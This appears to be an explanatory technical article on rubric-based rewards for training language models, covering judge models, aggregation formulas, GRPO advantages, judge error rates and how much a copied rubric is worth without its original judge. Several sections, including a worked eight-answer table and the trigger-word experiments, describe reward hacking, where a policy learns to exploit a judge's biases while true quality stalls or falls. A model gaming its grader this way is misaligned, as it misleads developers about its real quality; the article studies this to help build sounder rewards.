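# What a copied grading rubric is worth without the judge model that applies it

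## The parts of a rubric reward

A rubric reward is a number that scores a language model's answer during training. The score is based on a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets, and a simple rule turns those decisions into the score. Developers use rubric rewards for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Anyone who obtains the rubric can copy it, since it is short text, but the judge is a large model working under its own instructions and is much harder to inspect or transfer. A copied rubric may therefore retain most of the reward's usefulness or only a little of it.

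### Why developers train with rubrics

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, an ordinary program can set the reward by comparing the result with the known one or running tests. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that such hard rules are more difficult to exploit than a learned score, so developers can train on them at large scale. These rules only work where a program can clearly check the outcome.

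Many useful tasks have no such outcome. One question in a public training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A good answer needs a correct calculation, a safe dose and a reason for the dose, and it can be worded in many ways.

The older remedy is a reward model trained on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a model learns from the comparisons to output a score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. Wolfe notes that in safety training, the developer also has to adjust the preference data or collect it again when the criteria change. A developer who uses a rubric can edit a line of text instead.

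In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. Their best rubric reward beat a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. These results explain the interest in rubric rewards, though they cover only one base model and two fields.

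### Rubric, judge, judge prompt, calibration

The word "rubric" comes from educational assessment. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) list four properties of rubrics applied to language models: the criteria are in plain language, they have an explicit structure, they divide into independent units, and they are designed to allow independent and reproducible evaluation. The last property is an aim. If every criterion fully achieved it, any competent judge would return the same verdicts, and the copied text would be enough without the original judge model.

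A training rubric usually applies to a single prompt and consists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. They publicly released two sets of about 20,000 questions each, along with the rubrics.

The judge, also called a verifier or a grader, receives the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and returns verdicts. The training judge is the one whose verdicts the policy learns from. After training, researchers often check the result with a reference judge, which is a stronger model or a panel of models and can also be wrong.

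The judge prompt is the set of instructions and the output format that the judge receives with the rubric and the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prints its judge prompt in full. The judge must return an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, but it need not contain every example listed after "such as" or "including". These rules decide many verdicts, but they are in the judge prompt, so someone who copies only the rubrics does not get them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes more generally that wording, formatting and output format can all affect the scores.

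Calibration means checking a judge's verdicts against more trustworthy labels, from human experts or a stronger judge, and adjusting the judge where they differ. Wolfe recommends collecting good human labels and tuning the judge prompt until the verdicts align with them. Mahmoud and colleagues did the checking part, comparing their judges' verdicts with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field.

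Judges of this sort are generative reward models, which are language models that score an answer by writing out a verdict, often after some reasoning. Some are general-purpose models prompted to judge, and others are trained specifically for it. A conventional reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs only a score. It usually takes no rubric, because training has fixed its standard. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that generative reward models tend to do worse than conventional ones on tests of reward models. The advantage of generative models for rubric training is that they can apply new criteria without retraining.

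### From verdicts to one number

Aggregation is the rule that turns verdicts on single criteria into one reward. Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards from long and short rubrics comparable. A task with a checkable answer is the special case of one criterion with weight 1.

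The rubric supplies only the weights and the wording of the criteria. In a training run, the judge returns each $c_j$. The reward therefore depends on the judge and the judge prompt as well as on the prompt and the answer, although the notation shows $c_j$ as depending only on the last two.

A copier can also misuse the weights. The published rubric for the bicarbonate question has six positive weights that add up to 22, and a seventh criterion with weight −1 for an answer that "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection. Under the formula, a perfect answer would score 22/21, above the intended maximum of 1. In training, Gunjal and colleagues instead used weights of 1.0 for criteria labelled essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, and worded the pitfalls so that meeting them is good. A copier who put 0.9 on the published wording would reward answers for omitting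 the risks. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid the problem with a different formula, which adds the absolute value of a negative weight when the fault is absent and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

The weighted sum is explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with its importance labels, and returns a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation gave their strongest results overall, though they found fixed weighted sums easier to control and interpret, if sometimes brittle. Someone who copies only the rubric gets less of the reward under implicit aggregation, because the judge decides how much each criterion counts as well as whether the answer meets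 it.

The reward then goes to a training algorithm, most often GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, sixteen in the experiments of both Scale AI papers. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. An answer with a positive advantage $A_i$ becomes more likely, and an answer with a negative one less likely. If a judge added 0.1 to every reward in the group, the advantages would stay the same, because the mean would also rise by 0.1. But judges rarely differ by a constant amount. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports grading another model on HealthBench with its own judge, which gave a score 6.9 points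 above OpenAI's published figure on the full set and 6.4 points below it on one subset. The paper concludes that the offset depends on the type of criterion. Such an offset can remain after the mean is subtracted, because answers to the same prompt meet different criteria.

Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions where the rewards vary little. On those questions, one changed verdict can decide which answers the policy learns from.

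### Two judges, one rubric

The bicarbonate question shows how this happens. This example uses four of its seven published criteria, with their published weights, and two invented answers. Both answers apply the standard formula and reach a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq). Answer A recommends starting with about 150 mEq but gives no time period or reason. Answer B says to give only part of the total at first because rapid overcorrection is dangerous, but doesn't specify a starting dose.

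| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | judges disagree | not met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | met | met |
| Reward from judge 1 | | 13/17 = 0.76 | 12/17 = 0.71 |
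| Reward from judge 2 | | 8/17 = 0.47 | 12/17 = 0.71 |

Judge 1 decides that answer A meets the second criterion, because the question was about the first four hours and any dose given in reply must be for that period. Judge 2 requires the answer to state the period. Both readings are plausible, and criteria with several parts are a common source of such disagreements in real training runs.

If these two answers were the whole group, GRPO would give the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however wide the gap. Judge 1's scores would therefore train the policy to name a dose without a reason, while judge 2's would train it to give a reason without a dose, even though the rubric, weights and formula are the same. Replacing the published weights with those used in training changes the rewards to 0.79 or 0.50 for answer A, depending on the judge, and 0.71 for answer B, but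 the two judges still rank the answers in opposite orders.

One odd verdict counts for less in a group of sixteen. But a judge model that reads the time period into one answer will probably do the same with others, and those errors will all skew the scores in the same direction.

### How to count a judge's errors

A false positive is a verdict of "met" where the trusted label is "not met", and a false negative is a verdict of "not met" where the trusted label is "met". In the example above, judge 1 made one false positive if the strict reading is correct, and judge 2 made one false negative if the lenient reading is correct.

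Percentages for these errors are easy to confuse because they can have different denominators. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, agreed with their reference panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The three figures add up to 100, so each is a share of all verdicts. The usual false positive rate divides by the number of criteria that the answers failed, so if they failed half of the criteria, the same judge's rate would be 20.6%. On either count, this judge wrongly accepts more often than it wrongly rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of judge errors, finds that rubric judges in general "fail mostly by accepting".

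Plain agreement can flatter a judge. Suppose two judges each say "met" nine times out of ten, at random and without reading anything. They will still agree on 82% of verdicts (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement corrected for chance removes this effect. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each judge says "met". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the worked example the judges agree on seven of eight verdicts, or 87.5%. Judge 1 says "met" six times and judge 2 five times, so chance agreement is about 56% and kappa is 0.71. Many researchers would call that good agreement, yet the two judges reward opposite answers.

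### What the copier holds

Someone with only the rubric text has:

- the criteria, which give a fair picture of what the developer wanted from an answer;
- the weights or importance labels, if the file includes them;
- something that another judge, or a person, can apply straight away.

The same person lacks:

- the judge, in the exact version and with the settings that the developer used;
- the judge prompt, including its rules for criteria with several parts;
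- the aggregation rule, including what to do with negative weights;
- the trusted labels that would show whether a new judge applies the criteria as the old one did.

Some of the missing parts are easier to obtain than others. A judge prompt and an aggregation rule are text, like the rubric, and a paper may print them. Gunjal and colleagues print their judge prompt for implicit aggregation but not the one for explicit aggregation. Labels take experts time to produce. The judge may be a model that anyone can download, a commercial model that the copier can rent while the provider offers it, or an internal model that the laboratory does not release.

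Portability is how much of a reward's training value survives when a part of it moves to someone who lacks the rest. For a rubric it can be written as a fraction. Let $Q_0$ be the quality of the policy before training, $Q(R,J)$ its quality after training with rubric $R$ and the original judge setup $J$, and $Q(R,J')$ its quality after the same training with the copier's setup $J'$. If the original training helped, the portability of the rubric is

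$$P = \frac{Q(R,J') - Q_0}{Q(R,J) - Q_0}$$

A value of 1 means the copier loses nothing, and 0 means the copied rubric brings no improvement. The value can be negative if the copier's judge is so easy to fool that training makes the policy worse, and it can exceed 1 if the copier has the better judge. A rubric's portability is therefore always relative to a particular judge.

The fraction may include gains that don't come from the copied rubric, because the copier could also have trained with the new judge and no rubric. Computing the fraction also requires measuring $Q$, which for open-ended answers takes either human experts, who are slow and expensive, or a reference judge, which makes its own errors.

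## What theory says about training on an imperfect judge

A copier's judge will make mistakes that the original judge did not. Some mistakes only slow training, while others ruin the policy, and the overall error rate doesn't predict well which will happen. The outcome depends largely on whether the errors correlate with a feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce.

### Errors unrelated to the answer's features

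Suppose a judge credits a criterion with probability $t$ when the answer really meets it, and with probability $f$ when it doesn't. Suppose also that these probabilities are the same for every criterion and every answer. Then $f$ is the usual false positive rate and $1-t$ the false negative rate. If $s_j$ is 1 when the answer really meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the expected verdict is

$$E[c_j] = t\,s_j + f(1-s_j) = f + (t-f)\,s_j$$

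A weighted average of such verdicts has the same form. With $S$ for true satisfaction, the weighted share of criteria that the answer really meets, the expected reward is

$$E[r] = f + (t-f)\,S$$

Suppose the judge passes a criterion with probability $t = 0.9$ when the answer meets it and $f = 0.2$ when it doesn't. An answer with a true satisfaction of 0.8 then scores 0.76 on average, and one with 0.5 scores 0.55. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, but the better answer stays ahead. GRPO's normalisation removes the constant $f$ and the factor $t-f$. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the same point about a rubric's total weight. If the judge returned exactly these expected values, the policy would receive the same advantages as from a perfect judge.

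Real verdicts are yes or no, so the scores scatter around their expected values. With ten equally weighted criteria and independent errors, this judge ranks the two answers correctly about 86% of the time, ties them about 10% and reverses them about 4%. The errors favour no particular kind of answer, so over many groups they tend to cancel while the real difference accumulates. Learning is slower but goes in the same direction. At $t = f$ the verdicts contain no information about the answer, and when $t < f$ training favours the worse answers.

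Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this result for GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1. They write $J$ for $t-f$, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. In their analysis, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes over time as

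$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only $J$ can change sign here, so it decides whether wrong answers die out or take over.

To test the formula, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test results. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $t-f$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
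|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The theory predicts that every run with a positive $t-f$ would eventually reach the same accuracy. These runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they confirm the slower progress but not the common endpoint. Measured by the portability fraction, rewards with $t-f = 0.7$ kept 73% of the gain from perfect rewards, and those with 0.3 kept 40% or 23%. On a fixed training budget, then, even errors that don't change the predicted endpoint reduce the gain. More training may not recover the whole loss if the developer adds a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep the policy close to its starting point. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and Rad and colleagues show that this point depends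 on $J$.

In the two runs at $J = 0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula for the advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, gives a possible explanation. Early in training, about 87% of the answers were wrong, so a 70% false positive rate rewarded many of them and made $\sigma$ about 0.44. With a 70% false negative rate, almost every reward was 0 and $\sigma$ was about 0.19, so the gap was larger and learning began more than twice as fast. The formula favours false positives late in training, when most answers are right, but a lenient judge is a greater risk than a strict one for a copier whose policy is still weak.

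All of this assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same for every criterion. If they differ, the expected reward becomes

$$E[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j f_j + \sum_j w_j\,(t_j-f_j)\,s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

and the effective weight of a criterion is $w_j(t_j-f_j)$. In the bicarbonate rubric, a judge with $t-f$ of 0.5 on the recommended dose and 0.9 on the reason for a partial correction turns their weights of 5 and 4 into 2.5 and 3.6. Training then puts the reason ahead of the dose, although the copied rubric has them the other way round. A new judge can therefore change the direction of training with errors that are random within each criterion.

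### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on the question or the answer. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, which a program can always solve correctly, and built faults into the program. In one set of runs, the program accepted any answer that contained a certain word.

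Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of the problems before training and 85.6% after training with a program that graded answers correctly. When the program also accepted a random half of all wrong answers, the model still solved 82.2%. It solved 64.3% when the program accepted every answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the program accepted every answer containing "python". Two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

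The two words had such different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answer. It put "Certainly" before mostly correct working. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, and the policy had nothing more to learn from. It used "python" with code-like text and an invented output, so training reinforced a way of answering that gave wrong results.

Egashira and colleagues measure this link with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect judge would give to answers containing the trigger. They tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau below the normal result. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded from the answers and did little harm.

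The initial error rate did not predict these results well. A faulty program that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number had fewer false positives at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse policies. A program that rejected every answer in English began with a false negative rate close to 100%, yet it only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. The reliability of the error also mattered, since the policy didn't exploit the undeserved reward for "python" when it was given only half the time.

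These rewards were all or nothing. A rubric judge is more likely to add a little undeserved credit to an answer that also earns some honestly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of a judge $J_\phi$ under rubric $\mathcal{R}$ as

$$J_\phi(x,y,\mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

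where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r_{\text{true}}$ its true quality, $B$ the judge's combined biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

The following made-up group of eight answers shows how that can begin. The judge adds 0.30 to any answer that mentions every topic in the rubric, even if it covers some badly.

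| Answer | True quality | Bias | Noise | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.65 | 0.00 | +1.63 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.65 | 0.00 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.55 | −0.63 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.35 | −1.90 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.05 | 0.85 | +1.26 | +0.82 |
| 6 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +1.26 | 0.00 |
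| 7 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.05 | 0.75 | +0.63 | −0.82 |
| 8 | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.05 | 0.55 | −0.63 | −1.63 |

The best answer gets no reinforcement, and answer 7, which is below average, becomes more likely. The four answers that mention every topic have an average advantage of +0.63 from this judge, but under true quality their average advantage is −0.41. The policy will therefore mention every topic more often, and its answers will get somewhat worse. The judge's scores still depend on quality, since answers 5 and 6 score higher than answers 7 and 8, but in this group the bias has more influence.

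A copier can reduce the noise by asking the judge several times and averaging the scores, but this doesn't reduce the bias, because the judge adds the same 0.30 each time. Once all eight answers mention every topic, they all receive the same 0.30, which GRPO subtracts, so this bias stops affecting the ranking. A preference for length has no such limit, because the policy can keep making its answers longer.

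### When every answer gets nearly the same score

Training can still be slow with a judge that ranks answers perfectly if its scores are too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the spread of its scores over the answers the policy is likely to write. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement, which scales as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, regardless of accuracy.

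In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. They made a copy of the reward model that ranked every pair of answers the same way, and so had perfect accuracy, but squeezed the scores together to a variance of 0.111. Training on this copy raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts) correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall.

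That experiment used an algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so squeezing the scores together would be harmless if they had no noise. With noise, the division enlarges the errors along with the real differences. Suppose the true differences in a group have a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the table above, but a saturated judge shrinks it to 0.01 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Only a tenth of the variance in the scores then reflects quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how such noise affects the sign of the advantage. Under its assumption of independent, normally distributed errors, an answer one standard deviation better than the average of a group of eight would get a positive advantage only about 64% of the time.

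*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates grows as the reward variance shrinks. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In experiments with dense and noisy rewards, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without this division. Omitting it stops GRPO from magnifying the noise, but can't recover differences missing from the judge's scores. If a group's scores are all equal, the policy learns nothing from that group.

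Yes-or-no verdicts can saturate, with nearly every criterion marked as met, while agreement still looks high. Suppose answers meet 90% of the criteria, and a judge passes 98% of the met criteria ($t = 0.98$) and 90% of the unmet ones ($f = 0.90$). About 89% of its verdicts are right, but $t-f$ is only 0.08. A judge with $t = 0.85$ and $f = 0.15$ is right 85% of the time and has a $t-f$ of 0.70. Someone who chose by agreement alone would pick the first judge, which gives a much weaker training signal. This matters for copiers because the small models they use as replacement judges often produce saturated scores.

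The spread of scores also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for one starting policy and worse for a different one. A rubric criterion that every answer meets, or that none does, does not affect the ranking within the group. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate good answers from poor ones. In their model, once two criteria differ in these ways, no fixed set of weights makes the best use of the verdicts at every level of quality. A laboratory's weights may therefore suit its own policy better than they suit the copier's, even if both use the same judge.

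Some of a judge's errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that training can get stuck for a very long time on mediocre answers that earn a middling reward. A judge that wrongly scores those answers low can speed up progress.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

The classic measurements of training on a flawed score predate rubric rewards and come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they trained policies on a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Researchers have since seen similar curves with rubric rewards.

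Gao and colleagues measured the distance $d$ that a policy had moved from its starting point as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so their peaks came later and were higher. If judges behave like these reward models, training against a weaker judge will reach its best result earlier, and that result will be worse.

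Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Random noise doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are both normally distributed, a higher proxy score always means a higher true score on average. With equal variances, the true score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score.

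The amount of trusted data also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. If data remains the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The proof assumes that all knowledge of quality comes from the comparisons. A rubric judge also has the written criteria and what it learned in earlier training, so someone who copies the rubric may do better than this with few labels.

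### Predictions for a copier with a weaker judge

If the weaker judge's errors are random and about equally common on every criterion, the copier's training should mainly be slower, and portability should rise towards 1 as training continues. If the errors depend on a feature that the policy can produce, portability may look good early and then decline, possibly below zero. The copier would not see this decline in its own reward curve, which keeps rising. Training with a saturated judge should produce little improvement at any stage.

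These predictions are least certain for exploitable errors. *Checking the Checkers* calls the lack of a theory for such errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field. Both $t$ and $f$ can also change as the policy improves. The survey cites a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, so its $f$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A copier who measured the judge only once, on the untrained policy's answers, could miss such a change.

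The base model also affects how much reward error training can tolerate. According to the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $t-f$ was still 0.4.

In another case in the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same test from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. The theory predicts no gain from random rewards, where $t = f$, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the test questions were in the model's training data. The random rewards would have a portability fraction of 0.74, so anyone who copies a rubric and wants to know what it contributed also needs a control run with random rewards.

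## How often judges agree on the same criterion

A copier can test a replacement judge before training anything by giving it answers that another judge has already graded and counting how many verdicts match. With the same rubrics and judge prompt, some judge models match a panel of strong models on more than nine verdicts in ten, and others on barely six.

### One judge prompt, seven models

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics, and gave the answers to several judges with identical instructions. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives false positives and false negatives as percentages of all verdicts.

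| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
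| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each panel member matched the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and the best judges in the table come close to that. Anyone can download two of these judges, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. Size doesn't reliably predict agreement, since GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than Qwen3-30B-A3B but agrees with the panel far more often. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as their training judge, differs from the panel on about one in six medical verdicts and one in four science verdicts.

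Because the error figures are shares of all verdicts, they don't directly give the rates $t$ and $f$ that matter for training. Those also depend on how many criteria the answers met. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the untrained policy satisfied 27.6% of the criteria that ask for some content to be present, which carry about 90% of the rubric weight. If the answers met 30% of the medical criteria overall, the rates would be roughly as follows:

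- GPT-5 accepts 90% of the met criteria and 6% of the unmet ones, so $t-f$ is 0.84.
- GPT-4o-mini accepts 77% and 15%, so $t-f$ is 0.63.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B accepts 97% and 53%, so $t-f$ is 0.44.

On the same assumption, a program that always returned "not met" would match the panel on 70% of verdicts, more than Qwen3-30B-A3B does. But its $t-f$ would be 0, so a policy could learn nothing from it. GPT-5-mini would have about the same $t-f$ as GPT-5, even though it agrees with the panel less often.

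### Why a rubric can still narrow the gap

These large differences between judges seem to conflict with a result from Gunjal and colleagues, who found that a rubric brings small judges closer to large ones. They took 3,027 HealthBench questions with clinician-approved answers, had o3 write a deliberately worse version of each answer, and screened these versions by hand. Judges of several sizes rated every answer from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. A judge was right when it rated the approved answer higher. The rubric improved every judge, and the smallest ones gained most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less.

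Both results can be true, because ranking a good answer above a spoiled one is easier than deciding each criterion correctly. A judge with the rates estimated above for Qwen3-30B-A3B would wrongly accept about half of the criteria that each answer fails. If its errors were independent and there were ten equally weighted criteria, it would still rank an answer that meets eight of them above one that meets five about 71% of the time, tie them 18% of the time and reverse them 11% of the time. Ranking is harder in GRPO, which compares sixteen answers by the same policy, because these usually differ less than an approved answer and a spoiled one.

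In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar narrowing on harder pairs. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference for one answer. For each pair, annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria from the instruction, without seeing the answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

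| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, the judges were up to 18.5 points apart. With the human rubric, six of them were within 3 points of each other, and only GPT-4o-mini stayed well behind. Replacing the human rubric with the judge's own lowered scores by 22 to 28 points, much more than switching between any of those six judges did. For ranking these pairs, the rubric therefore mattered more than the choice among good judges. The result favours rubrics somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead a judge without one.

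Rankings of whole models are even steadier, because they average over thousands of verdicts. *MedPsy* (2026) compares medical models on HealthBench with three judges. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest scores throughout and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, but the order of the models barely changed. The order can stay stable even when many verdicts change. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models with two Japanese versions of the HealthBench rubrics, one machine-translated and one that physicians had adapted to Japanese care. The two rankings were similar (Kendall correlation 0.82), but 17.7% of the verdicts on the modified criteria flipped.

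### Agreement with human experts

A panel of models can share mistakes, so researchers also compare judges with people. OpenAI, for example, tested HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data for this comparison came from 186 physicians, who gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The verdicts covered 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, not the criteria written for a single conversation.

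OpenAI measured agreement by macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of criteria that both the judge and the physician marked as met, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the false positives and false negatives. Macro-F1 is the plain average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". It penalises a judge that favours the more common verdict. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

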